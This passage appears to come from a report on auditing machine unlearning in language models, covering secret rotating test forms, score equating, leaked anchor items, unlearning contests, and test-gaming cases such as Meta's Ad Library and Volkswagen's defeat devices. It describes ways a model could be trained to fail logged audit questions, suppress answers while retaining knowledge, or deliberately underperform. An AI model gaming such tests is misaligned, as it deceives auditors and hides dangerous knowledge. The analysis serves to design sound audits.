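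It isn't clear that anyone should unlearn chemistry. Li and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity but used their chemistry questions only to measure hazardous knowledge. They were unsure whether removing the chemistry would reduce the danger enough to justify the loss of general ability. Their biology results illustrate the possible loss, since RMU cut one model's score on an ordinary virology test from 52% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Before paying for quarterly chemistry forms, an auditor should find out whether any provider intends to claim that it has removed hazardous chemistry knowledge.

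### Too few experts and too many secrets

Finding enough experts may be harder than finding the money to pay them. Few people write these tests, and some have worked on more than one. Harmon Bhasin worked on both BioSecBench-Refusal and *ABC-Bench*, and SecureBio staff contributed to ABC-Bench and WMDP. If the same few people write every form, a provider has a better chance of learning their style. Some specialists also have ties to the companies under test. For example, OpenAI recruited scientists to write both FrontierScience and LifeSciBench. Others can't accept the work because their employers restrict paid outside jobs, according to SecureBio's guide. For questions too dangerous to publish, the auditor may also need writers and reviewers with security clearance. If the auditor used WMDP's checks, each biology or chemistry question would need several of these people.

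The items then need secure storage. Wintermute and colleagues published two example tasks and restrict access to the full set. SecureBio keeps its questions away from AI developers, hides the writers' names from reviewers and designs the test so that no model can access all the underlying information.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how good a test is. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise for company reports on chemical and biological tests. Each report would state how many items the test has and how its developers checked them, and would include at least one example with the dangerous parts redacted. The company would show any omitted sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would add a statement to the report. A removal certificate could follow the same rules, with the auditor showing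 its items to a second, independent body.

Rotation makes a leak more serious each year if the auditor keeps old items. At 500 new items a quarter, the pool reaches 2,000 items after one year and 20,000 after ten. If the chance of a leak is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%. The danger also depends on what the answers reveal together. Ackerman and colleagues warn that answers to a minority of questions can add up to instructions for a whole task, and the same is true of a stolen answer key. A pool that covers every step of an attack, sorted by task, would be especially useful to a thief.

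The auditor can reduce the risk by following WMDP's example and asking only about knowledge close to the most dangerous kind, not that knowledge itself. It can also commission each form shortly before using it, store questions and answers separately, and delete both after the round. But once it deletes the old questions, it can't reuse any in a later form to check whether the new ones are harder.

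## Whether scores from different rounds can be compared

Changing the questions between rounds makes it harder to tell whether a lower score means the model knows less. Suppose each round has 200 four-option questions. A provider's unlearned model scores 31% in spring, and the version it submits in autumn scores 27%. The auditor also gives both tests to a saved copy of the model from before unlearning.

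| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's score | 75% | 68% |
| Unlearned model's score | 31% | 27% |
| Original model's margin over guessing (25%) | 50 points | 43 points |
| Unlearned model's margin over guessing | 6 points | 2 points |
| Above-chance knowledge left | 12% | 5% |

The last row, knowledge left, is the unlearned model's margin divided by the original's. It fell by more than half between the rounds, but the fall could be sampling error. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.31 × 0.69/200 + 0.27 × 0.73/200), or 4.5 points, which is larger than the 4-point drop. Knowledge left fell by about 7 points, with a standard error of about 10. The auditor would need about 1,000 items a round for a 4-point drop to be twice its standard error.

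The questions may also have become harder. The original model hasn't changed, so if it answers consistently, its fall from 75% to 68% must come from the questions. An unlearned model that still had 12% of the knowledge would score 25 + 0.12 × 43, or 30.2%, in autumn, so difficulty explains less than one point of the unlearned model's drop.

A change in the mix of topics could explain the whole difference in scores. Suppose a model has lost everything except one topic, on which it still scores 55%. Its expected score is 31% if 40 of the 200 items cover that topic but 27% if only 13 do, even though it knows just as much in both cases.

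A total score can't separate these causes from a real change in the model. *Changes in standard of candidates taking the MRCP(UK) Part 1 examination*, a study of a British exam for doctors, likewise describes question difficulty and candidate ability as entirely confounded when only overall performance is known.

### How exam boards equate their tests

For about a century, exam boards have had to make scores from different versions of a test comparable. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the practice to the US Army's intelligence test in the First World War. The test's developers randomly assigned questions to several versions, partly to prevent cheating, and then checked how difficult each version was.

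Boards now write every form to the same specification, with a fixed number of items on each topic. These forms are meant to be parallel, or interchangeable, but they still differ slightly in difficulty, and test equating corrects for this. An auditor can adopt the topic quotas with little effort, which would prevent the change in topic mix in the example above.

Linear equating, a simple method, treats two scores as equal if they lie the same number of standard deviations above or below the average for their form. Suppose a group averages 60% on the spring form with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 54% on the autumn form with a standard deviation of 9. An autumn score of 45% is one standard deviation below average, so it corresponds to 50% on the spring form.

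This works only if the two forms have something in common. The board can give both forms to the same people, divide one large group between them at random, or put the same anchor items in both. ACT's *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods* (2013) explains that the groups' scores on the anchors show which group is stronger, so the board can work out which form is harder. Moses repeats a long-standing recommendation of at least 20 anchors or 20% of the test, which would be 40 items on a 200-item form. The anchors should cover the same topics as the whole test and have similar average difficulty.

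The MRCP(UK), the membership exam of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, shows how a board can carry a pass mark from round to round. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) describes how the board changed its method. Examiners used to estimate how many borderline candidates would know each answer, and the board combined these estimates with limits on the pass rate. In 2008 the board fixed the Part 1 pass mark at 521, on a scale where candidates averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100. Anchor items, about a third of each paper, are used to place the paper on that scale, and the board converts 521 into the percentage needed to pass it.

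After the change, the correlation between Part 1 and Part 2 scores rose slightly, from 0.605 to 0.623. This is weak evidence for equating because the candidates also changed over those years, but the exam did replace its questions without asking examiners to set a new standard each time.

### Item response theory

The MRCP(UK) uses item response theory, which estimates an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each item on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

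P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. A version for multiple-choice items adds two more numbers:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here, c is the chance that someone with very little ability answers correctly, and a measures how sharply the item separates stronger test takers from weaker ones.

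This method can be applied to the two rounds by treating all the items on a form as equally difficult, with a = 1 and c = 0.25, and setting the spring difficulty to 0. The original model's spring score of 75% implies an ability of 0.69, and its autumn score of 68% implies that the autumn items have a difficulty of 0.40. The unlearned model's ability is −2.44 in spring and −3.20 in autumn. If its ability had stayed at −2.44, it would have scored about 29% on the autumn form. By this method, harder questions explain about two points of the drop, compared with less than one by the simple ratio. The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about how a model with little knowledge responds to harder questions.

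Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to language models at a large scale in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrating five benchmarks on the answers of more than 3,000 models. Their system, ATLAS, gives each model items suited to its estimated ability and needs only 30 to 89 items per benchmark. To save computing, they calibrated the items in separate batches and then had to put the batches on one scale. They needed no anchor items for this, because every model had answered every item, so the models themselves linked the batches. An auditor can give a frozen model any number of test forms, because it doesn't get tired or learn from earlier forms as people do.

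As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, these formulas assume that a model with higher θ has a higher chance of success on every item, yet models can differ systematically in which items favour them. Unlearning is meant to create such differences, since the model should stay strong in general biology but lose its knowledge of a few dangerous parts.

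Translated forms raise a similar difficulty. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) assumes that a question is equally hard in every language, so it attributes any gap in scores to the model's ability in that language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) instead tests for shifts in difficulty. It aligns each language's scale with the English one using the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings vary least across languages, then checks the remaining items for shifts. If an awkward translation makes a question harder, an auditor who assumes equal difficulty could mistake the lower score for successful unlearning.

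### Questions made from one template

Testers call the items produced by varying a template's contents an item family. If every item in a family were equally difficult, an auditor could calibrate the template once and then generate comparable test forms indefinitely.

Earlier experiments suggest that difficulty can vary a lot within a family. For roughly a third of the historical facts in Singh and colleagues' worst-case test, the original model failed the single question but answered at least one variant. Changing the contents of a template can also make it harder. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) made a harder version of an existing set of generated mathematics problems by drawing the random contents from a larger and more challenging range.

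Variation in difficulty within a family has little effect on the average score on a long form. Suppose the original model's chance of success varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 200 independently generated items, the average would vary by only about 1.4 points. Replacing the templates is riskier. If a form uses ten templates and average difficulty varies from template to template by the same 20 points, a new set of ten could shift the original model's score by about 6 points in either direction.

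Keeping the same templates makes test forms more comparable, but it also gives the provider a pattern to recognise. The auditor could write a large stock of templates, calibrate each on a sample of its items and retire some after every round. The calibration should include unlearned models, because a change such as Thaker and colleagues' "SARS-CoV-2" option can make items harder only for those models.

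### Anchors have to be repeated, and repeated items leak

Exam boards also worry about leaked anchors. According to *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, an item that some candidates know beforehand should become easier, distinguish strong from weak candidates less well, and fit the statistical model worse. In a removal test, a leaked item becomes harder, because the provider can train its model to get the item wrong.

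The MRCP(UK) exam seems to have avoided the problem. McManus and colleagues compared the difficulty of 477 non-anchor Part 1 questions on their first and second uses and found no significant change. But doctors have to memorise questions in an exam room, whereas a provider that runs its own model receives the exact text of every question and can find the repeated ones by comparing its records of two rounds.

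Leaked anchors can distort a score more than other leaked items, because the auditor uses them to adjust the rest of the score. Suppose a model would score 40% on both the spring and autumn forms, which are equally difficult and have 200 items each, including 40 shared anchors. Before the autumn round, the provider trains the model to guess on the anchors, which lowers its score on them to 25%. The auditor concludes that the model's knowledge has fallen by 15 points. Because the model still scores 40% on the other 160 items, the auditor also concludes that the new items are 15 points easier than the ones they replaced. After the adjustment, 40% on the new items counts as 25% on the spring scale, which is the score expected from guessing on every item.

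One response is to change the anchors. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes chains in which the first and second forms share one set of anchors, and the second and third forms share another. This protects an exam against candidates who obtain a few old questions, but it offers little protection against a provider that keeps and trains on the whole spring form, because the autumn anchors must come from that form.

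Anchor questions can remain secret if the auditor runs the submitted model on its own computers, because the provider never receives them. Otherwise, the auditor needs a way to link scores from different rounds without repeating questions.

### Scores near chance say little about difficulty

A well-unlearned model gets most of its right answers by guessing, so the auditor can learn little about the difficulty of the form from its score. In the example, subtracting one standard error from the autumn score of 27% gives about 24%, which is below the guessing level and corresponds to no ability in the formula. Adding one standard error gives an ability of about −2.2, which is higher than the spring estimate. The data are therefore compatible both with a model that can only guess and with one that has learned slightly more since spring.

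The theory also implies that each item provides little information about the unlearned model's ability. With a = 1, an item provides about ten times as much information about the original model's ability, when that model has a 75% chance of answering correctly, as about the unlearned model's, when that model has a 31% chance. If the unlearned model's chance is 27%, the ratio is about 77.

Linear equating makes a different error here. On the scales used earlier, it converts an autumn score of 25% to about 28% in spring. But a model that guesses should score 25% on both forms, because a question's difficulty doesn't change the chance of guessing the right answer.

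Calibration therefore has to rely on models that still have the knowledge. Li, Tang and colleagues excluded the weakest 0.1% of models from their calibration because near-zero response patterns made the estimates unstable. Weber and colleagues found in simulations that estimated item difficulties had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true values when guessing was impossible and 0.76 when the chance of guessing correctly was 25%. They recommend formats that rule out guessing, which supports using short-answer items in removal tests.

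Even a good calibration can mislead, because the questions that are hardest for the original model may be the easiest for an unlearned one. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, this was true of three-hop questions. If an auditor replaced one-hop questions with three-hop ones, the original model's score would fall and the new form would look harder. The auditor would then adjust the unlearned model's score upwards, even though the new form was easier for that model.

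The difficulty of a test item depends on who takes it, even among people. McManus and colleagues compared UK and overseas graduates of similar overall ability and found a significant difference in difficulty on 52% of 5,329 Part 1 items. An auditor can limit this problem by fixing the number of items for each question type and each topic, and by reporting unusual question types separately.

### Running the same models on every form

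The auditor can compare forms without reusing questions by keeping a panel of frozen models on its own computers and running all of them on each new form. The panel should include the original model, other models with the same knowledge, models unlearned by several methods, and at least one that never had the knowledge. The panel's scores show how the forms differ for each kind of model, and the provider sees each item only once.

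LiveBench, a public benchmark for general ability, already works in a similar way. White and colleagues replace about a sixth of its 1,000 questions in each update and keep the new ones private for a month. They limit the leaderboard to 40 or 50 models so they can test every model on about 200 questions each month. An auditor with 200-item forms would face a similar workload.

LiveBench doesn't put its versions on a common scale. Its developers choose which tasks to replace partly by how easy they are, so an unchanged model's score will tend to fall. They also change the topics, and one update added 50 spatial reasoning questions. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page notes that each release keeps the tasks and scoring rules fixed, which makes comparisons within a release fair. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and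 refreshed ones for assessing the newest models when contamination is the main concern.

The panel must consist of models with stored weights, not commercial services. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) cites OpenAI's warning that results from a live model can differ from those at its launch. If a company updated a panel model between rounds, the auditor could wrongly attribute the resulting change in scores to the questions.

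A small panel of models is enough to compare whole forms but not to calibrate individual items. In Weber and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between estimated and true item difficulties averaged 0.42 with 25 test takers, 0.82 with 100 and 0.97 with 500. Related language models also make similar mistakes, so 25 of them may provide less information than 25 independent test takers.

Panels also become outdated. When Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 at their strictest setting. The auditor should therefore add newer models regularly and run both the old and new panels on at least one common form before retiring the old panel.

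WMDP comes closest to a trial of two forms on an unlearned model. Li and colleagues used the 122 sensitive biology questions they had withheld as a second test for the language model Zephyr-7B. Unlearning with RMU reduced the model's score on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning.

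The scores before unlearning suggest that the two sets were about equally hard for a model with the knowledge, although with 122 items the standard error is over four points. The scores after unlearning show that the effect of RMU extended to more hazardous questions, but they are weak evidence about difficulty, because a model that is almost guessing gets about the same score on any four-option test. The trial covered one small model and one method. Neither set of questions was used in the RMU training, so the result doesn't show how the scores would compare if a provider had trained its model to fail the public set.

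### A pass mark that is fair in every round

To issue a certificate, the auditor only needs to know that the pass mark is equally strict in both rounds, not whether a score of 27% in autumn is equivalent to 29% or 30% in spring.

The auditor can set the pass mark from the original model's score on the same form. Suppose a model fails if it keeps more than 10% of the original's above-chance knowledge. The pass mark is then 25 + 0.10 × 50, or 30%, in spring and 25 + 0.10 × 43, or 29.3%, in autumn. This adjustment is less than one percentage point, while the standard error of the unlearned model's score is over three. A model that still had 12% of the original's above-chance knowledge would pass the autumn form about 40% of the time. For multiple-choice forms of this length, adding items would improve the certificate much more than refining the scale.

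The original model has to be authentic. If a provider gave it extra training in the subject and raised its spring score from 75% to 95%, the pass mark would rise to 32%. The auditor should obtain a copy before unlearning begins and use the same one in every round.

A retraining reference is a better standard because it shows what a model without the knowledge can guess or work out. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, still scored about 34% on WMDP after the most guessable items were removed. If a clean model scored 34% on the spring form, an unlearned model's 31% would be no evidence of remaining knowledge, and the 12% in the example would come entirely from assuming that a model without the knowledge scores 25%. The reference should take every new form, since some forms will contain more cues than others. Its results also show whether the pass mark is too strict, as it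 was in Yang and Yeung's experiments, where the reference almost always failed.

The auditor shouldn't set the pass mark from the other models submitted in the same round. If the lowest-scoring half always passed, for example, half would still pass even if every provider's unlearning became worse. The MRCP(UK) exam study mentioned at the start of this section describes how passing a fixed proportion of candidates can hide changes in their ability, and cites a decline in standards at the American Board of Internal Medicine between 1983 and 1988.

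With short-answer items, the auditor can keep the same pass rule and change the number of items. Suppose a model passes only if it gets every item wrong, and the auditor wants a 95% chance of catching a model that retains 5% of the original's knowledge. If the original answers 75% of the items correctly, such a model should answer 3.75% correctly, and the auditor needs 79 items. If the original answers 68% correctly, the auditor needs 87. This assumes that a clean model would get no items right and that the retained facts are spread evenly over the items.

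A common scale is useful mainly for tracking progress over several years. To find out whether the autumn model retains less knowledge than the spring one, the auditor can give both models the autumn form, if it kept the spring weights. Using the same form also reduces the sampling error. Suppose the spring model scores 31% and the autumn model 27%, and exactly one of them is right on 40 of the 200 items. The standard error of the 4-point difference is then about 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 if each had taken a different form of the same length. The provider may have prepared the newer model for the auditor's style of question, so a lower score could still reflect better suppression of the knowledge rather than removal.

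## Experience with hidden and changing tests

In two public contests, researchers had to pass an unlearning test on data they couldn't see. Outside machine learning, companies with far more at stake have faced tests they could watch or recognise. None of these cases involved a certificate for a large language model, so how well each one applies depends on who held the test and what those being tested could see of it.

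### Two unlearning contests

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. Teams were given a small image classifier that predicted people's age group from photographs of their faces. They had to make it forget some of the people it had trained on, whose photographs made up about 2% of the training data.

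Entrants submitted code, but the organisers withheld the photographs, the original model and the retrained models. They also hid the statistical attacks used for scoring, so that nobody could tailor an algorithm to them. Their system ran each entry 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 models retrained without the forgotten people. For each forgotten photograph, the most successful attack gave an estimate of ε, which certified removal uses to measure distance from retraining. Each increase of 0.5 in ε halved the points for that photograph, and a loss of accuracy lowered the total score.

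During the competition, entrants could see their scores on a public leaderboard and use them to improve their code. To award the prizes, the organisers ran the code again with a new random choice of people to forget. This works like a rotating test because the prizes depended on a new version of the test. It guards against code that suits only the first group of people, but not against code that suits the scoring rule, which stayed the same. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that entrants had developed their methods by repeatedly improving their scores under that rule.

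A later experiment gives some idea of how well the methods worked on other data. The organisers applied seven of the leading methods to images of handwritten characters, keeping the original settings or adjusting them slightly. Some still beat existing methods, but others didn't. The organisers left out the entry that had finished fifth because they couldn't reproduce it.

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for language models, run by researchers at Amazon and four universities. Two models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, had memorised invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Entrants received some of these documents for practice, and the organisers kept the others for the final evaluation.

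Here too, the organisers asked for code instead of finished models. An unlearning method needs the data it is supposed to remove, so entrants working on their own computers would have needed the secret documents. They could then have retrained the models without those documents and scored very well. That would be cheating in a contest for new methods, although it would be the best possible result in an audit.

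Each team could submit up to five versions of its code, and the best one counted. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would on average be about 1.2 standard errors above the true level. Ramakrishna and colleagues don't compare the entries' scores on public and private documents, so the contest doesn't show whether the methods overfitted the practice data.

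It does show that secret questions can miss what another test detects. The team that finished second made the larger model get every question about the private forget set wrong. But the model scored only 0.048 out of 1 on a test for traces of training data. That score is

1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

where AUC measures how well an attack separates documents the model trained on from similar ones it never saw, and 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.048 means an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.02, so the attack could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. The organisers took this as a sign that some of the information was still in the model. It could also mean that unlearning had made the forgotten documents unnaturally improbable. In its own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team argues that the contest's scores for training traces and word overlap can't fully establish successful unlearning.

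The organisers reported only one likely case of gaming, which involved a pass mark. To qualify, the larger model had to score at least 0.371 on MMLU, the general knowledge test, which was three quarters of its original score. Most entries finished above that mark, and the organisers suspected that teams had deliberately stopped unlearning before their scores fell below it. One team that unlearned further had a higher final score than the winner (0.711 against 0.706), but the organisers disqualified it because its MMLU score was 0.275. MMLU is public, so any team could check how close it was to the limit. If an auditor refreshes only the questions about forbidden knowledge, providers can still check their scores on the unchanged questions about permitted knowledge and stop unlearning before they fail.

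Both contests tested a method on data that the organisers chose, whereas a certificate concerns one model. An auditor could copy the design by taking the provider's code and running it on a forget set that the provider hasn't seen. This would suit requests to delete personal data, because new ones keep arriving, but would work less well for hazardous biology, because the provider knows the subject in advance and can prepare.

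### Searches that Meta could watch

Entrants in the contests never saw the hidden data because the organisers ran the code. Japanese regulators lacked this protection in 2024, when they were looking for fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They used the Ad Library, a publicly searchable database of advertisements on Meta's platforms. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes Meta's response based on internal documents.

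Meta's staff regarded the regulators' searches as a test of the company. They identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the decline. Japan didn't introduce the compulsory identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta had estimated that adopting these checks everywhere would cost it about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. It then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries.

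A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. But search results are a fair sample of a platform's advertisements only if the company treats the ones that regulators look for like all the rest. The advertisements that the staff found were gone, but regulators could no longer use searches to estimate how many others remained.

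New search terms would probably not have helped the regulators for long. Meta took its list from searches it had observed, so it could add new terms as they appeared. It also changed the library so that a new search triggered another fraud check on the advertisements returned. The regulators' searches would then have helped clean up the results, whatever terms they used.

Much the same could happen with a provider that runs its own model and can log every prompt. It could train the model to fail the logged questions before the next round, or use a filter that checks each question as it arrives. Godinot and colleagues cite the Meta case as a reason for hiding the scored questions within a larger set. Unlearning is harder to audit in one respect, because deleting an advertisement removes it for everyone, whereas a model that has learned to fail one question may still reveal the same fact in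 answer to another. The auditor therefore needs a frozen copy of the weights before asking the first question, and should not reuse any question the provider has seen.

### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Car makers have dealt with predictable tests for much longer. Emissions tests used to take place in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

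More than one company's cars had high emissions on the road. *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* (2020) reports that most European diesels of two earlier generations emitted significantly more nitrogen oxides on the road than the laboratory test allowed. This can happen without software that recognises the test, because engineers can tune an engine to run cleanly under the few conditions the test covers. An unlearning method that suppresses answers to just one style of question produces a similar gap between test results and behaviour in ordinary use.

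Europe responded with a test in real traffic, using portable equipment to measure the exhaust. The plan, described in ICCT (2016), began in January 2016 with testing for monitoring only. From September 2017, new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. By January 2020, the allowance was to fall to 1.5 times the limit, or 120 milligrams.

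Emissions then fell. TU Dresden (2025) concludes from roadside measurements of cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023 that the road test finally brought diesel cars into line with requirements. Some diesels still relied on the allowance. A factsheet from the German campaign group DUH lists a Ford Focus that emitted 119 milligrams per kilometre on the road and another diesel that exceeded 100 in each of three tests.

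Roadside instruments also don't need the car maker's cooperation. Grange, Farren and colleagues analysed 23,000 roadside readings of British diesels from 2012 to 2018. They found that emissions from the affected Volkswagen engines changed after the scandal in a way that emissions from other makes and models didn't. For an AI service, the nearest equivalent is sending questions from ordinary customer accounts.

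The record on cars supports testing under realistic conditions more than it supports changing the questions. Europe made its test both less predictable and more like ordinary driving, while the scandal had drawn attention to the whole industry, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed. A road test also directly measures what an emissions limit is for, which is clean exhaust in traffic. Unlearning is harder to test this way because a model that never reveals a dangerous fact in ordinary use may still hold it. Testing an AI model under ordinary use could support a claim that a service is safe to use, but not that the provider has removed the knowledge.

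When regulators introduced a more demanding emissions test, they let cars emit more than twice the laboratory limit. Providers facing harder unlearning tests are likely to ask for similarly lenient pass marks, and an auditor who agrees should set a date for ending the leniency.

### What the law asks for

European law gives people a right to erasure but doesn't provide a test for whether a model has unlearned their data. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. The article doesn't mention unlearning and sets no rules for test questions, including whether to keep them secret or replace them. It also covers only personal data, so it provides no basis for certifying that a model has unlearned information about biological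 weapons.

Lin and colleagues note that Google alone received 3.2 million deletion requests between 2014 and 2019, and that the companies Everalbum and Clearview AI kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it. European data protection authorities can inspect AI systems and impose penalties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, is investigating how unlearning could help companies comply with deletion requests.

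Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate such a model itself, appoint independent experts and request access. Neither article mentions unlearning, secret items or refreshed questions, although Article 92 could give an auditor the access that secret testing requires. The Act's voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in a test. That risk matters even more in a removal test, because the provider wants a low score. But the call for outside evaluators doesn't in itself settle whether their questions should be secret or how often they should change.

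Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Yearly audits would be a convenient time to introduce new test forms, but a general audit requirement wouldn't by itself require the auditor to test for removal or replace the questions.

Before any authority could issue a removal certificate based on such duties, it would have to decide what counts as passing. In their 2025 survey, Xue and colleagues found no standard framework for verifying unlearning, and they cite work in which the same model passed one check and failed another. Tiwary and colleagues observe that the usual evaluations don't test whether a provider can give users any evidence of deletion. Their own measure of such evidence is calculated by the provider, so an independent auditor would have to repeat the calculation before accepting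 it.

### Who could keep the questions

The people who held the secret data included Google employees in the first contest and Amazon employees in the second, and both companies develop language models. This mattered little when the data were face photographs and invented biographies, but in a certification scheme it would let one provider see in advance the questions that its own models and its competitors' would have to fail.

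A government institute could hold items too dangerous for most people to see and could have legal powers to obtain access to models, but it might come under pressure to pass a company its government favours. An independent evaluator would be further from politics, and biology already has working examples in the restricted question sets of SecureBio and *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Those tests measure abilities and refusals, however, and no company needs its model to fail them before it can sell it. If providers paid for certificates, the evaluator would have a financial reason to keep them satisfied.

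A consortium could share the cost, but every member with access to the pool could leak it. Dividing the pool would limit the damage. Suppose three organisations each contribute 20 short-answer items to a 60-item form, and none sees the others' items. A model that retains 5% of the domain has about a 5% chance of getting all 60 wrong. If one organisation leaks its items and the provider suppresses those answers, the chance rises to about 13%. If each organisation contributed 30 items instead, 60 would remain secret after one leak and the chance would stay at about 5%. This assumes that the leaked items don't help the provider suppress the other answers, so each organisation should cover different facts.

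Whoever holds the test items also needs somewhere to run the model. The SemEval organisers could evaluate models of up to seven billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A frontier model needs much more computing power, and its provider may refuse to let the weights leave its data centre. Unless the auditor controls the machines there, the provider can see the items once the test begins, and only the unused items in the pool stay secret for future rounds.

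### Contesting a question that nobody may see

A provider that fails a secret test can object that it had no chance to challenge the questions. The objection is serious because faulty items can decide the result. As an earlier example showed, a strict form will fail almost every honest provider if even one item in ten covers permitted knowledge. Software problems can also affect the result. The SemEval organisers had to modify almost all the submitted code before it would run on their system. One team did poorly on the larger model because a bug made its code stop early. The team fixed the bug in time for the smaller model and came third. A provider that fails an audit needs a similar chance to find out why.

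Much of the secrecy can end when the round does. If the test concerns personal data or a novel, the auditor can show the provider the form and answer key after announcing the result, except for any anchor items it plans to reuse. The other items have no further use under a rotating scheme. The provider would learn something about the auditor's style, but if it had run the model itself, it would already have learned that from the questions.

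The auditor can't release answers about dangerous biology so freely. Instead, it could let an independent expert with the necessary clearance, accepted by both sides, examine the disputed items. This would take little work with short-answer items, because a model fails such a form by answering a few questions correctly. If it gets three right out of 59, the expert has to check only those three. The expert could then report whether each answer shows forbidden knowledge, without revealing the question to the provider. On a four-choice form, a model gets many items right by guessing, so the expert would have to review the whole form.

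The provider could also ask the auditor to give the same form to a comparison model known to lack the knowledge, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models for biology. If that model also fails, the form is probably faulty. A pass wouldn't prove the form sound, because a larger model without the knowledge might infer more of the answers. The auditor can publish the comparison model's score without revealing the items, which would give the provider some evidence for its case.

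Giving providers the right to a second test weakens the certificate if passing either test is enough. Suppose each test form wrongly fails 5% of models that have forgotten the forbidden knowledge and wrongly passes 5% of models that retain a significant amount of it. If the two forms make independent errors, allowing a second attempt reduces wrongful failures to 0.25% but raises wrongful passes to almost 10%. Scoring both forms together as one longer test, with a suitable pass mark, could reduce both kinds of error. It still wouldn't help a provider if both forms used the same mistaken definition of what the model should have forgotten. For providers to be able to challenge that definition, the auditor would have to publish it before the first round, even if it kept all the test items secret.
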